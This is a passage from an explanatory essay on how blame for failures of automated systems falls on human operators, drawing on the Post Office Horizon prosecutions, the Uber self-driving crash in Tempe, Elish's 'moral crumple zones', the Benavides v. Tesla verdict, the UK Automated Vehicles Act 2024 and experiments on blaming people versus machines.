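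Eventually she signed accounts declaring cash that the branch did not have. In January 2008 auditors found the branch about £74,000 short. The Post Office suspended her and prosecuted her for false accounting, which she admitted, and for theft, which she denied.

Her lawyers had little to support a defence based on computer error until May 2009, when a trade magazine published the stories of seven subpostmasters with unexplained shortfalls. Computer Weekly's *Former Post Office legal boss referred to disciplinary council* describes that article as the first exposure of the scandal. Her lawyers obtained an adjournment, hired a computer expert and asked for more of Fujitsu's records. They argued that the court should stop the case because the Post Office had not supplied those records, but the court let it go ahead.

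At the trial in October 2010, the main witness on Horizon was Gareth Jenkins, a Fujitsu engineer. The jury heard about one fault, first identified at the Callendar Square branch in Falkirk. Jenkins said Fujitsu had fixed it in 2006, and he did not think it had affected West Byfleet. The prosecutor argued that if the computer had gone wrong, Misra would have noticed. The judge reminded the jurors that they had no direct evidence of her taking money, and no sign of it in her spending. He asked whether they accepted the prosecution's case that Horizon was a tested and reliable system. They convicted her of theft, and the judge sentenced her to 15 months in prison when she was eight weeks pregnant.

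Nobody told the jury about a fault that Post Office and Fujitsu staff had discussed shortly before the trial. At about 60 branches, Horizon had removed a discrepancy from the subpostmaster's screen while leaving it in the Post Office's central records. According to a note of the discussion, publicity could affect court cases in which branches were disputing Horizon's data. Jenkins had written a paper on the fault, which reached the Post Office's criminal lawyers on the Friday before the trial opened but was never given to the defence.

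This fault affected a new version of Horizon that branches began using in 2010, so it cannot have caused Misra's shortfalls. It was still important evidence for her because it contradicted the prosecutor's argument that a subpostmaster would notice if Horizon went wrong.

After the verdict, a Post Office lawyer told colleagues he hoped it would discourage other defendants from joining the "Horizon bashing bandwagon". In 2013 Simon Clarke, a barrister advising the Post Office, warned that Jenkins had not told courts about faults he knew of, and said the company should stop using him as an expert. Misra's lawyers did not learn of that advice until 2020, during her appeal. Jenkins told the inquiry that nobody had properly explained an expert witness's duties to him. The Court of Appeal quashed Misra's convictions in April 2021.

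### The presumption that a computer was working

English law once required anyone relying on a computer record to show that the computer was reliable. The Ministry of Justice's *Use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* (2025) sets out the old rule, section 69 of the Police and Criminal Evidence Act 1984. A court could admit a computer-produced document as evidence of the facts in it only if the party relying on it showed that there were no reasonable grounds for thinking improper use had made it inaccurate. That party also had to show that the computer had been working properly at the relevant times, or that any fault had not affected the document's accuracy.

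In 1997 the Law Commission, the official body that recommends changes to the law, advised Parliament to repeal section 69 and put nothing in its place. Parliament did so in 1999. Since 2000, courts in England and Wales have presumed that a computer was working correctly. But if a defendant shows that the software may have been faulty, the party relying on its records must prove that it was working.

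The prosecution still had to prove theft beyond reasonable doubt. But the presumption applied to the first step, showing that money was missing, and in a case like Misra's there was little else to prove. If jurors accepted that £74,000 was missing from a branch she controlled, and that she had falsely declared the branch to be in balance, they could easily infer theft. To challenge the first step, she needed evidence of a fault, most of which Fujitsu held. Even the Post Office had to ask Fujitsu for detailed transaction data, and its contract limited how many requests it could make each year without paying more. A defendant therefore needed the records to show that there might be a fault, but struggled to justify demanding them until she could point to one.

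Subpostmasters faced similar trouble in civil cases. Lee Castleton, who ran a branch in Bridlington, called the helpline 91 times about his shortfalls. The Post Office sued him, and he represented himself in the High Court because he could not afford a lawyer. In 2007 the court ruled that he was bound by the accounts he had signed and ordered him to pay £321,000 for the Post Office's legal costs, which bankrupted him.

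### The case for keeping the presumption

The Law Commission gave its advice partly because computer systems were becoming too complicated for a witness to certify that every part had worked. It also thought section 69 missed the usual sources of error, because most computer mistakes were either obvious at once or caused by people entering the wrong data. Solicitors Journal's *Reimagining access to justice in a digital age* objects that the presumption rested on incorrect conclusions by the Commission. Horizon supports the objection, since a duplicated entry could look exactly like missing cash. Misra's prosecutor had also assumed that errors would be obvious when he told the jury that she would have noticed them.

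Ministers have since defended the rule on different grounds, arguing that a change could slow down prosecutors and courts because nearly every criminal case uses computer evidence. Baroness Kidron, an independent peer, quoted Conservative and Labour ministers who had made this argument in almost identical terms in 2024. Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Baroness Kidron contributions to the Victims and Courts Bill 2024-26* (2026) records her reply that evidence used so widely should not remain above the law.

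The worry about delay applies most strongly to bringing back section 69 unchanged because, as the Ministry of Justice pointed out, the old wording could now cover text messages and emails as well as accounting software. The Ministry suggested limiting any reform to evidence that software generates, such as Horizon's accounts or the output of a fraud detection program, and excluding photographs, messages and breathalyser readings. This would remove most of the extra work, although excluding breathalysers is awkward because they also calculate a result that a driver can't check.

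Section 69 might not have saved Misra, because Fujitsu could have supplied a witness to declare that Horizon was working. Its employees kept signing court statements that closely followed the wording of section 69 long after Parliament had repealed it, and a Fujitsu witness used the same standard paragraph in the High Court in 2019. Existing law also required the Post Office to disclose known faults, whatever courts presumed about computers. A stronger rule would have to give defendants access to fault records, or at least make prosecutors produce them before relying on the system. Stephen Mason, a former lawyer who has long campaigned for reform, wants a regularly updated code of practice for judges and lawyers, according to Computer Weekly.

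The ministry asked for evidence on the presumption between January and April 2025. In February 2026 Baroness Chakrabarti, a Labour peer, proposed restoring section 69 through the Victims and Courts Bill, arguing that the presumption in effect reversed the burden of proof in some cases. Parallel Parliament's *Victims and Courts Bill Debate* (2026) shows that she withdrew the amendment after the justice minister, Baroness Levitt, said the government was listening. Levitt asked peers to "leave it with me" and blamed the delay on a lack of legislative time.

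By 10 March the discussion had moved to court procedure rules. In Parallel Parliament's record of that day, one peer asked Levitt to pursue the matter through the civil rules as well as the criminal ones, but complained that the plan left the absurd presumption in place. The bill became law on 29 April 2026, according to Westminster Brief's *Victims and Courts Act 2026* (2026).

### Alleged victim, investigator and prosecutor

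When a shop suspects an employee of theft, it normally reports them to the police, who investigate and pass a file to the Crown Prosecution Service. Either body can decide that the shop is wrong. But English law also allows private individuals and companies to prosecute, and the Post Office itself brought roughly 700 of the cases that ended in conviction. In these cases, the Post Office claimed to have lost the money, its own investigators questioned the suspects, and its own lawyers decided whether to charge them.

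Combining these roles created a conflict of interest. A prosecutor must follow up evidence that points to innocence and disclose it to the defence. For the Post Office, such evidence would also have counted against the system on which it ran its whole business. It also had money to recover. The Post Office charged Jo Hamilton, who ran a village branch in Hampshire, with theft even though its own investigator had reported finding no evidence of it. Its lawyers dropped the charge after she pleaded guilty to false accounting and repaid £36,000 that she did not owe. They would not accept a plea that blamed Horizon for the loss.

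Independent prosecutors did not always make better decisions than the Post Office, and could still be wrong when they depended on it for evidence. The Crown Prosecution Service brought some of the cases, as did prosecutors in Scotland, where the Post Office had no power to prosecute. Computer Weekly's *‘It beggars belief’ as DWP ‘drags its heels’ over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) reports that the Department for Work and Pensions prosecuted about 100 subpostmasters over alleged benefit fraud, with the Post Office's support.

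The Post Office insisted that Horizon was working correctly, so the fault had to lie with the subpostmasters. This differs from the usual case, in which an organisation shifts responsibility onto a machine by saying that the machine made the decision. Subpostmasters became the moral crumple zone for a system they could neither inspect nor repair. The Post Office wrote the contract, chose to prosecute and could have stopped at any time. Fujitsu could not withdraw a charge, but it could have corrected what its employees told the courts.

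### How the convictions fell

In 2017, 555 subpostmasters led by Alan Bates, who had lost his branch over a false shortfall, took the Post Office to the High Court. The Post Office spent more than £100 million of public money fighting the case, according to Computer Weekly. In March 2019 Mr Justice Fraser ruled that a shortfall in Horizon was not enough to make a subpostmaster liable, and that the Post Office had to show a real loss for which the contract made her responsible.

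In his second main judgment, in December 2019, he found that bugs in Horizon could create false shortfalls and had done so many times, and that the version in use until 2010 was "not remotely robust". The claimants had settled a few days earlier for £57.75 million, most of which went on legal fees and repaying the funders of the case.

The civil judgment left the criminal convictions in place. A Crown Court overturned six of them in December 2020. In April 2021 the Court of Appeal considered 42 more and quashed 39, including those of Misra and Hamilton. It held that the Post Office's failures of investigation and disclosure had made fair trials impossible, and that prosecuting these people at all had been an affront to justice. The court said the Post Office had in effect tried to reverse the burden of proof by presenting Horizon as reliable and refusing to consider that it might not be.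 It dismissed the other three appeals because those convictions did not depend on Horizon's evidence.

Individual appeals were slow. Some of those convicted had died and others wanted nothing more to do with the courts. By early 2024 judges had overturned only about a hundred convictions, and a television drama about Bates had made the delay a political problem. Parliament then passed the Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024, which took effect on 24 May (Mayer Brown, 2025). The Act quashed every conviction in England, Wales and Northern Ireland that met its conditions on the date, the type of offence, the prosecutor and the use of Horizon at the branch. Scotland passed its own law.

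No judge looked at the individual cases, and ministers accepted that the Act might clear a few guilty people. Some lawyers were uneasy about Parliament overturning court decisions. But a case-by-case review would have needed reliable evidence of what each branch had lost, and in many cases nobody had ever had it. The Act did not cover prosecutions by the Department for Work and Pensions, whose review was still unfinished in July 2026.

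### The inquiry, the police and compensation

Williams's inquiry heard 298 witnesses over 226 days. He published the first volume of his report on 8 July 2025, covering the harm to subpostmasters and the efforts to compensate them. He found a "real possibility" that 13 people had killed themselves because of Horizon. Payne (2025), in *Post Office bosses ‘maintained fiction’ Horizon was accurate, inquiry concludes*, quotes his early conclusion that senior and more junior Post Office employees "knew or, at the very least should have known" that the original Horizon could make errors. City AM reports that Fujitsu employees also knew about bugs.

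Five volumes are still to come, including most of the findings on individual responsibility. Williams said in July 2026 that they were "some months away" and that he would publish them together (Williams, 2026, *Progress Update from Sir Wyn Williams*). He must first warn the people and organisations he intends to criticise and consider their replies.

Nobody has yet stood trial for the way the Post Office obtained the convictions. At the end of November 2026 the police were concentrating on 15 suspects and had interviewed 12 of them under caution, according to Rowe's *Police 'focussing on 15 suspects' in Post Office Horizon scandal probe*. They had 135 investigators and hoped to have 200 by April, but had said earlier that they would need 210 to have files ready for prosecutors by late 2027 or early 2028. By May they had collected eight million documents, according to Computer Weekly's *Sir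 Alan Bates questions UK government commitment to Post Office criminal investigation*.

Jane MacLeod, the Post Office's chief lawyer from 2015 to 2019, faces a solicitors' disciplinary tribunal, but only over her alleged failure to cooperate with the inquiry's request for oral evidence. The regulator is still investigating solicitors over the scandal itself.

Compensation has moved faster than the criminal investigation, though many claimants have waited years for it. People whose convictions were overturned can accept a fixed £600,000, while those in the two main schemes for people without convictions can accept £75,000. Anyone who thinks they lost more can ask for a full assessment. In October 2025 Railton, who chairs the Post Office, reported in *We apologise unreservedly* that more than £1.2 billion had been paid to 9,100 people.

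Williams criticised the "unnecessarily adversarial attitude" of the Post Office and its advisers towards claims. The Department for Business and Trade's *Government response to the Post Office Horizon IT Inquiry report (volume 1)* (2025) records his recommendation that claimants receive what a civil court would award them. Hyde (2026), in *Inside the Post Office compensation scandal*, argues that the process was still slow and adversarial in April 2026, and blames the Post Office's approach more than its lawyers. The Post Office had once required claimants to explain losses they could not see, and under a full assessment they then had to document real losses from many years before.

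The government has funded the payments. Fujitsu's European head told MPs in January 2024 that the company had a moral obligation to contribute. Two years later, Chakrabarti was still asking ministers what Fujitsu had done to repay taxpayers and victims.

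## Automated car crashes and the law on who answers for them

On the night of 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The car belonged to Uber's self-driving unit, the Advanced Technologies Group. Rafaela Vasquez, the only person inside, had the job of watching the road and taking over in an emergency, but she was looking down towards her phone. Unlike most of the subpostmasters convicted over Horizon, who had done nothing wrong, Vasquez had neglected her job, so it is harder to tell whether she took more blame than she deserved.

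### The last six seconds in Tempe

The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the crash from the car's records. The sequence below, taken from its report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), starts when the car was travelling at 44 mph and its radar first detected Herzberg about 350 feet ahead.

| Seconds before impact | Classification of Herzberg | Software's prediction or action |
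|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | Not in the car's path |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Switches between vehicle and unknown object | Switches between stationary and travelling along the next lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Travelling along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Partly in the car's lane; plans to steer around it |
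| 1.2 | Bicycle | Fully in the car's path; holds back emergency braking for one second |
| 0.2 | Bicycle | Sounds an alarm and plans to slow down gradually |

The software predicted an object's path from its type and previous positions, but it discarded those positions whenever it changed the type. Herzberg was walking steadily across the road, yet the software kept treating her as a new object that had not moved. It could predict that a pedestrian would cross away from a crosswalk only if it recognised her as a pedestrian and kept tracking her as one, which it never did. Uber knew that people crossed roads this way. Its drivers met them routinely and trained for them with motorised dummies.

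Uber had added the one-second delay because the software sometimes detected hazards that did not exist, and braking hard for each one would have been dangerous. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard and the driver time to take over, but no alarm sounded when it began. After the second had passed, the software would brake hard only if it could avoid the collision entirely within its braking limits. If it could not, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have made the impact less severe.

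The Volvo also had a factory-fitted automatic braking system. Uber switched it off whenever its own software was driving, because the two systems' radars could interfere and the brakes were not able to prioritise between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's walk across the road. Its system avoided her in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to under 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed that the sensors worked perfectly. Uber's engineers were able to resolve the conflict after the crash by changing the frequency of Uber's radar and arranging for both systems to run together.

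Uber's system reported no faults during the journey. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) stress in *Unsafe at any AUC* that accidents can happen when all components meet their specifications, because the danger lies in how they work together. In Tempe, the delayed braking made sense only if the driver was ready to act during the delay.

### The driver and her employer

Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme when the car left Uber's depot. Over the next 39 minutes, she looked down towards the phone for about a third of the time the car was moving. She looked down again about six seconds before the impact, looked up with one second left, and began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit Herzberg. Vasquez told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet, but its records showed that she had not touched it. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two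 to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start responding, and would probably have avoided the crash or reduced its severity.

The investigators also considered why she was not watching. Vasquez had completed the same route in autonomous mode 73 times. People are poor at monitoring a machine that rarely fails, and they tend to get worse as the machine gets better. Researchers call this *automation complacency*, and the NTSB described her distraction as a typical effect of it. That description is a little generous to Vasquez. Complacency readily explains why her gaze would wander, but she had started the programme before she reached a public road, and she knew that Uber prohibited drivers from using their phones.

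Uber had good reason to expect this kind of behaviour. Between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 drivers breaking the phone rule, and it dismissed nine and retrained the others. A camera recorded every driver, but managers seldom watched the recordings unless someone had reported a problem. Investigators found no sign that anyone had checked Vasquez's recordings. Uber had given her an award for her performance in the last quarter of 2017.

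Until autumn 2017, Uber had put two people in each car, one to watch the road and the other to record the software's mistakes on a laptop. It then gave both tasks to one person with a tablet, which let it put more cars on the road. Fortune (2019) noted that Cruise, a self-driving company affiliated with General Motors, used two people per car. Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety department and no manager whose main job was safety. Arizona had not asked Uber to submit a safety plan before testing on public roads.

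The NTSB gave Vasquez's failure to monitor the road as the "probable cause" of the crash. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment and supervision as contributing factors, along with Arizona's weak oversight and Herzberg's decision to cross away from a crosswalk while impaired by methamphetamine. The central reservation had signs directing pedestrians not to cross there, but it also had a brick feature that looked like a path. The city later replaced the bricks with rocks.

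By law, the NTSB does not assign fault or legal liability, but a reader who saw only its probable cause would learn about the driver's phone and not about the company that had switched off the Volvo's automatic emergency braking.

### The prosecution of Vasquez

The decision on criminal charges first fell to the Maricopa County Attorney, whose office covers Tempe. That office had worked with Uber, so it passed the case to Sheila Polk, the chief prosecutor of neighbouring Yavapai County. Polk (2019) explained the conflict of interest in a letter returning the case a year after the crash. According to Phoenix New Times, she had found "no basis for criminal liability" on Uber's part. This removed the conflict, so the Maricopa office again had to decide whether to charge Vasquez, Uber's employee.

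Prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide in September 2020 (*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, Arizona State Law Journal). The charge carried at least a year in prison, according to KTNV. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and the judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation (Billeaud and Snow, 2023, *The backup driver in the 1st death by a fully autonomous car*). The court could reclassify the offence as a misdemeanour if she completed her probation.

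Uber faced no criminal charge, but it quickly settled with Herzberg's family. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's permission to test in the state, and the company stopped testing on all public roads for nine months. It laid off Vasquez when it closed its Tempe operation in May 2018.

Uber set the rules for the test and had the records that could have shown how its drivers behaved. It could have grounded the whole fleet, kept the second driver or watched the recordings. Vasquez could only have braked the car she was in, but she was the only person prosecutors charged.

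### Three Mile Island and Air France 447

A year after the crash, *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) used Tempe as a recent example of a much older pattern. The front of a car crumples to protect the people inside, and Elish compares this to the way a human operator absorbs blame and so protects the technology's reputation. She developed the argument from two accidents, one at a nuclear power station and one on an airliner.

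In March 1979, maintenance workers trying to clear a blockage at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania accidentally cut off the flow of water that removed heat from the reactor. The reactor shut down automatically, as designed. But a valve that had opened to relieve pressure stuck open, and cooling water drained away. Workers had also left other valves closed after a test two days earlier, which blocked the replacement water, and no indicator in the control room showed the mistake.

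The operators had no direct gauge of the cooling water, so they inferred the amount from a connected tank, which stayed full. They concluded there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps, and more than a third of the reactor's core melted.

Two weeks later, the *Los Angeles Times* ran the front-page headline "Nuclear Accident Blamed Primarily on Human Error". A presidential commission described wider problems at the plant and recommended more attention to how people interact with control systems, but it still wrote that the accident would have been a minor incident "except for human failures". Elish accepts that the operators made the accident worse, but she objects that "human error" meant the people in the control room and left out the people who had designed it. It also left out the managers, who had known about problems with the blocked equipment for weeks and had saved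 money by cutting corners on valve tests.

The pilots of Air France Flight 447 had more information than the operators at Three Mile Island, but in a form that was hard to use. Their Airbus was flying from Brazil to France in 2009 when ice blocked the sensors that measured its speed. The autopilot disconnected, and the plane switched to a mode without the usual protection against a stall. A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift. One of the junior pilots raised the nose, although recovering from a stall requires lowering it.

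The other junior pilot tried to take over, but the controls gave neither pilot any physical sense of what the other was doing. The angle then became so steep that the computer rejected the reading as invalid, and the stall warning stopped. Whenever a pilot lowered the nose, which was the right response, the reading became valid again and the warning came back. The plane hit the Atlantic four minutes and 20 seconds after the sensors froze, killing all 228 people on board.

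French investigators attributed the crash to a combination of causes, including the crew's actions, their training and the feedback the plane's systems gave them. Airbus already knew that the sensors could ice up and had begun replacing them, but this plane still had the old ones. American news reports concentrated on the pilots. Elish cites a CNN story that didn't mention the known icing problem or the replacements until its second half.

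She attributes the focus on pilots partly to how regulators certify autopilots. An autopilot meets the standard if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take control. Certification tests the software but not how well it works with a surprised pilot. If the software meets the standard and a handover still fails, only the pilot can be said to have malfunctioned. US aviation rules also make the pilot in command directly responsible for the aircraft, however much of the flying the computer does.

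Elish's evidence is a small selection of headlines and official reports. It shows that public accounts concentrated on operators, but it can't show how much the average reader blamed them, which later experiments on car crashes address more directly. She also gives a counterexample, the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s because of a software error. The press blamed the computer. The technicians couldn't see the fault, and investigators had already traced it to the manufacturer by the time the accidents became public. She therefore expects moral crumple zones mainly after sudden, widely reported accidents, when an operator is the most visible person involved.

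### Whether Vasquez was a moral crumple zone

Tempe fits this pattern in some ways. The day after the crash, before the NTSB had published any findings, a newspaper quoted the local police chief as saying that Uber was probably not at fault and that charges against the driver were possible. When Elish wrote, it was uncertain whether Vasquez had been watching her phone or the tablet she was supposed to use. The NTSB's final report later found that she had been watching her phone.

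Vasquez had much more control than the operators at Three Mile Island. Her view of the road was clear, her brakes worked, and the rule she broke was easy to follow. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone could reasonably expect a backup driver to respond instantly. Her job was to watch the road, which on the NTSB's estimate would have given her at least two seconds to respond. The need to respond instantly would be a strong defence if her job had been to wait for the alarm, which left her a fifth of a second.

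She was therefore at fault, but she can still be given too large a share of the blame, because Uber's failings were greater. Her inattention disabled one safeguard in one car, whereas Uber had weakened several across its fleet. The company had also caught enough drivers with phones to know that the remaining safeguard, the driver's attention, was unreliable.

The best defence of the outcome is that criminal law punishes individuals for serious and provable faults. A driver watching television is an easy case to explain to a jury, whereas Uber's decisions were spread across many people, and some had respectable technical reasons, such as preventing false alarms. This justifies prosecuting Vasquez but does much less to justify treating Uber differently, since the reasons for switching off the Volvo's automatic braking do not explain why nobody watched the recordings.

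### Benavides v. Tesla

A civil court can divide responsibility between parties, even those who would not be defendants in a criminal trial. In April 2019 George McGee was driving a Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, using Autopilot, which steers the car and controls its speed but requires the driver to stay alert. He dropped his phone and reached down for it, and the car went through a junction at about 60 mph and hit a parked vehicle. The crash killed Naibel Benavides, 22, who was standing nearby, and seriously injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

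Angulo and the family of Benavides sued Tesla in federal court in Miami. Tesla argued that McGee alone was responsible. He had taken his eyes off the road and kept his foot on the accelerator, which overrode the system's control of the car's speed. Tesla also said that no car available in 2019 could have prevented the crash.

The claimants agreed that McGee had driven badly. But they argued that Tesla let people use Autopilot on roads it had not designed the system for, and did too little to make sure drivers were watching the road. They also argued that Tesla and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had led drivers to overestimate what the system could do. McGee testified that he had trusted the car to brake if something was in its way.

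On 1 August 2025 the jury found McGee 67 per cent responsible and Tesla 33 per cent.

| | Amount |
|---|---|
| Total compensatory damages | US$129 million |
| Tesla's 33 per cent share | About US$43 million |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | US$200 million |
| Total awarded against Tesla | About US$243 million |

McGee had settled with the claimants separately and was not a defendant at the trial. The percentages of fault applied only to the compensation. The punitive damages were an additional penalty for Tesla's own conduct, so Tesla faced by far the largest bill despite its smaller share of fault.

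Tesla immediately said it would appeal. It also argued that a pre-trial agreement limited punitive damages to three times its share of the compensatory damages, which would reduce the total to about US$172 million. The claimants read the limit as three times the full compensatory damages, which would leave the verdict unchanged. In February 2026 the trial judge, Beth Bloom, refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial.

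The jury's percentages were a judgement, and another jury might have chosen different ones. But the jurors had to consider how Tesla's design had made a driver's mistake more likely or more dangerous, while still holding the driver mainly responsible. Nobody publicly divided responsibility this way for the Tempe crash, because Uber settled. Uber's position was arguably worse than Tesla's, since it employed and trained its driver and had a camera pointed at her.

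### The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024

Benavides's family waited more than six years for a verdict on who was responsible. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 is meant to settle much of that question before a car goes on sale. The Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission proposed the scheme in 2022, and Parliament passed it in May 2024.

A vehicle can be authorised as self-driving only if it can travel safely and legally without a person monitoring it in order to intervene immediately. Ministers must set safety principles that aim for authorised vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. The Act then assigns responsibility to different parties according to their roles:

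- The *authorised self-driving entity*, usually the manufacturer or software developer, is responsible for making sure that the vehicle continues to meet the legal test.
- The *user-in-charge* is a person in the vehicle who is in a position to drive but is not driving while the self-driving feature is on. This person has immunity from prosecution for the way the vehicle drives itself, but remains responsible for matters such as insurance.
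- A *licensed operator* oversees journeys in vehicles that need no user-in-charge, such as driverless taxis, and must detect and respond to problems during them.

A self-driving feature may issue a request for the user-in-charge to take over, which the Act calls a *transition demand*. The user must get enough time to respond, and the vehicle must keep driving safely during that time. The immunity ends when the period runs out, even if the user has not taken control. If the user fails to respond, the vehicle must still be able to deal with the situation safely, for example by stopping.

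A regulator can fine the authorised entity, or suspend or withdraw its authorisation. A company commits a crime if it gives the regulator false safety information or withholds relevant information, and the offence is more serious if someone dies as a result. The Act also creates inspectors to investigate incidents without assigning blame, much as the NTSB does. An earlier law, passed in 2018, makes the insurer compensate people injured by a self-driving vehicle and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault.

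### Tempe under the British rules

If the Tempe crash had happened in Britain with the Act fully in force, Vasquez would probably have had no immunity. Uber's car needed someone to watch the road and intervene immediately, so it would have failed the self-driving test. She would legally have been an ordinary driver, and prosecutors could have charged her with causing death by careless or dangerous driving. The Act protects users only once a regulator accepts that a car can drive without supervision, so it does not cover people who test cars before then.

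The result would have been different if Uber had somehow obtained authorisation for the same software. Vasquez would then have been a user-in-charge, with no duty to watch the road and with immunity for how the car drove. An alarm 0.2 seconds before impact could not have counted as a proper transition demand, so she would still have had immunity when the car hit Herzberg. She might have committed a separate offence by using her phone, but she would not have been answerable for the death.

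Uber would have had to explain to the regulator why its software discarded a pedestrian's earlier positions and delayed emergency braking. Uber could have faced prosecution if it had concealed these features when it applied for authorisation. If it had disclosed them, the regulator would have had to explain why it approved the car. Herzberg's family could have claimed from the insurer without first proving who was at fault, although a court could have reduced the payment because of how she crossed the road.

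### Progress and objections

Most of this scheme depends on detailed regulations. In June 2025 the government said it would allow small commercial pilots of driverless taxis and buses from spring 2026 and aimed to implement the full Act in the second half of 2027. It began consulting on the safety principles the same month, and in December 2025 asked for evidence on the wider system of authorisation, licensing and investigation. Until a regulator authorises a vehicle, nobody can be a user-in-charge, and a person who relies on a driver assistance system such as Autopilot is still the driver.

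In 2023, the House of Commons Transport Committee criticised the proposed comparison with a careful and competent driver as too weak and too vague. The comparison is difficult partly because self-driving cars make different mistakes from people. A car that removes the risk of drunk driving but sometimes fails to recognise a pedestrian pushing a bicycle could be safer on average than human drivers and still kill someone whom a careful driver would have seen. The government will have to decide in its safety principles whether a good average safety record is enough.

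Another objection is that immunity for users may leave nobody to prosecute after a death. The Act does not make a company guilty of a crime merely because its car drove dangerously. General offences such as corporate manslaughter still apply, but they are difficult to prove against large companies. Supporters can reply that a regulator that can take a whole fleet off the road prevents more deaths than convicting one driver does, but this depends on the regulator having the staff and technical knowledge to challenge what manufacturers tell it.

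The transition demand also preserves some of the problem Elish found in aviation. A person who has been reading or watching a film must understand an unfamiliar situation and start driving before a deadline. The same committee warned that people who drive less will become less skilled at it, so they may be least prepared when they have to take over. The Air France pilots failed to recover even though they were professionals and had more than four minutes. If regulations set the transition period too short, a user who takes over badly or not at all could still become the moral crumple zone.

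## Experiments on whom observers blame

The headlines and official reports that Elish studied show whom public accounts blamed, but not how much readers agreed. To study how people assign blame, psychologists use short invented stories called vignettes. Participants read about a harm that a person and a machine both contributed to, then rate how much each caused it and how much blame each deserves, often from 0 to 100. Some experiments also let participants impose a punishment. Researchers randomly assign participants to versions of the story that differ in one respect, such as whether a person or a machine was steering. If average ratings differ between versions by more than chance would explain, the change in the story is the likely cause.

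### When driver and car both make a mistake

Awad and Levine (2020) applied this design to a car with two drivers. The main driver steered, while the second watched and had to step in if the main driver made a mistake. Each could be a person or a machine. In some stories, the main driver was on a safe course, but the second took over and swerved into a pedestrian, who died, so only the second made a mistake. In others, the main driver was heading for the pedestrian and the second did not step in, so both made a mistake.

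When only one driver erred, participants put most of the blame on that driver, and whether the driver was a person or a machine made no reliable difference. When both erred, participants in all five studies blamed the person more than the machine, but how much more varied widely from study to study.

| US participants | Story | Extra points for the person, out of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 786 online workers | Short description | 16.9 |
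| 382 online workers | Short description | 17.5 |
| 389 online workers | Car hits five pedestrians instead of swerving into one | 3.6 |
| 375 online workers | Mock newspaper report | 10.7 |
| 2,000 adults, nationally representative | Same mock newspaper report | 2.6 |

The first three figures combine ratings of blame and causation, and the last two cover blame alone. The last two groups read the same reports, and the difference between 10.7 and 2.6 is too large to attribute to chance, so it is probably due to differences between the participants. The online workers in the first three studies had a median age of 32 or 33, compared with 49 in the national sample. For Americans in general, the better estimate is 2.6 points, which is a small effect.

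Participants also blamed the machine less when it shared control with a person. In a car with two machine drivers, the machines received a blame score of 68. A machine paired with a human driver received 57 as the main driver and 53 as the second. This looks like a bias, because the machine behaved the same way in both cases, but participants may have assumed that one company had built both machines in the two-machine car and was responsible for both mistakes.

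Some participants rated the car and others rated its manufacturer, and the two received similar scores. The leniency therefore extended to the manufacturer, which, unlike the car, can be held accountable for a death.

The person in these stories could have swerved as easily as the machine, so Awad and Levine's results show that people blame a person more than a machine for the same mistake. Elish made the stronger claim that operators take the blame for systems they barely control.

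### Punishing people who delegate

In 2017 Lufthansa's fares rose sharply after its main domestic competitor went bankrupt, and the airline blamed its automated booking system. The head of Germany's competition authority replied that "companies can't hide behind algorithms". In *Hiding Behind Machines*, Feier, Gogoll and Uhl (2021) used real money to test whether people can do so.

The researchers recruited 149 participants at a German university. Each solved ten logic puzzles and then chose whose answers would decide a bonus for somebody else. They could use their own answers or delegate, to another participant in one group (76 people) and to an algorithm in the other (73 people). The researchers programmed the algorithm to make mistakes as often as the people in the room, so that nobody would have a reason to think it better or worse than a person.

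Participants then judged the person who had made this choice for them by raising or cutting that person's pay by up to €4. They set an amount for each combination of choice (delegating or not) and outcome (success or failure). On average, they added money even after a failure.

| Average added after a failure | Chooser used own answers | Chooser delegated |
|---|---|---|
| Group that could delegate to a person | €0.73 | €0.83 |
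| Group that could delegate to an algorithm | €0.85 | €1.30 |

The difference in the first row could easily be due to chance. The difference in the second row is just significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.041). If delegating made no difference, a gap at least this large would appear about four times in a hundred. After a success, delegating made no significant difference in either group.

This is weak evidence that using a machine protects people from blame. It rests on one of four comparisons, and Feier and colleagues did not directly test whether delegating to an algorithm helped more than delegating to a person. They call the experiment exploratory and ask for replications. Participants also did not seem to expect leniency, since 56 per cent delegated to the algorithm and 46 per cent to a person, a difference that could be due to chance.

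### Outrage at a discriminating algorithm

*Algorithmic Discrimination Causes Less Moral Outrage than Human Discrimination*, by Bigman, Wilson and colleagues, provides stronger evidence of leniency. In most of its eight studies, participants read about a technology company that hired few women because its application screener, either a human resources specialist or an algorithm, rated women lower than men.

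In the main test, with 770 participants, outrage averaged 73 out of 100 when the specialist discriminated and 61 when the algorithm did. The effect size, Cohen's *d*, which is the difference between the averages divided by the typical spread of the ratings, was 0.42. Researchers usually call 0.2 small and 0.5 medium. Among 1,503 people chosen to resemble the British population, *d* was 0.26. Smaller studies of race and age discrimination also found less outrage at the algorithm.

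Bigman and colleagues enlarged the main test after the result from the first 240 participants fell short of statistical significance. Adding participants in this way makes a false positive more likely, but the researchers disclosed the change and registered it in advance, and the other samples support the finding.

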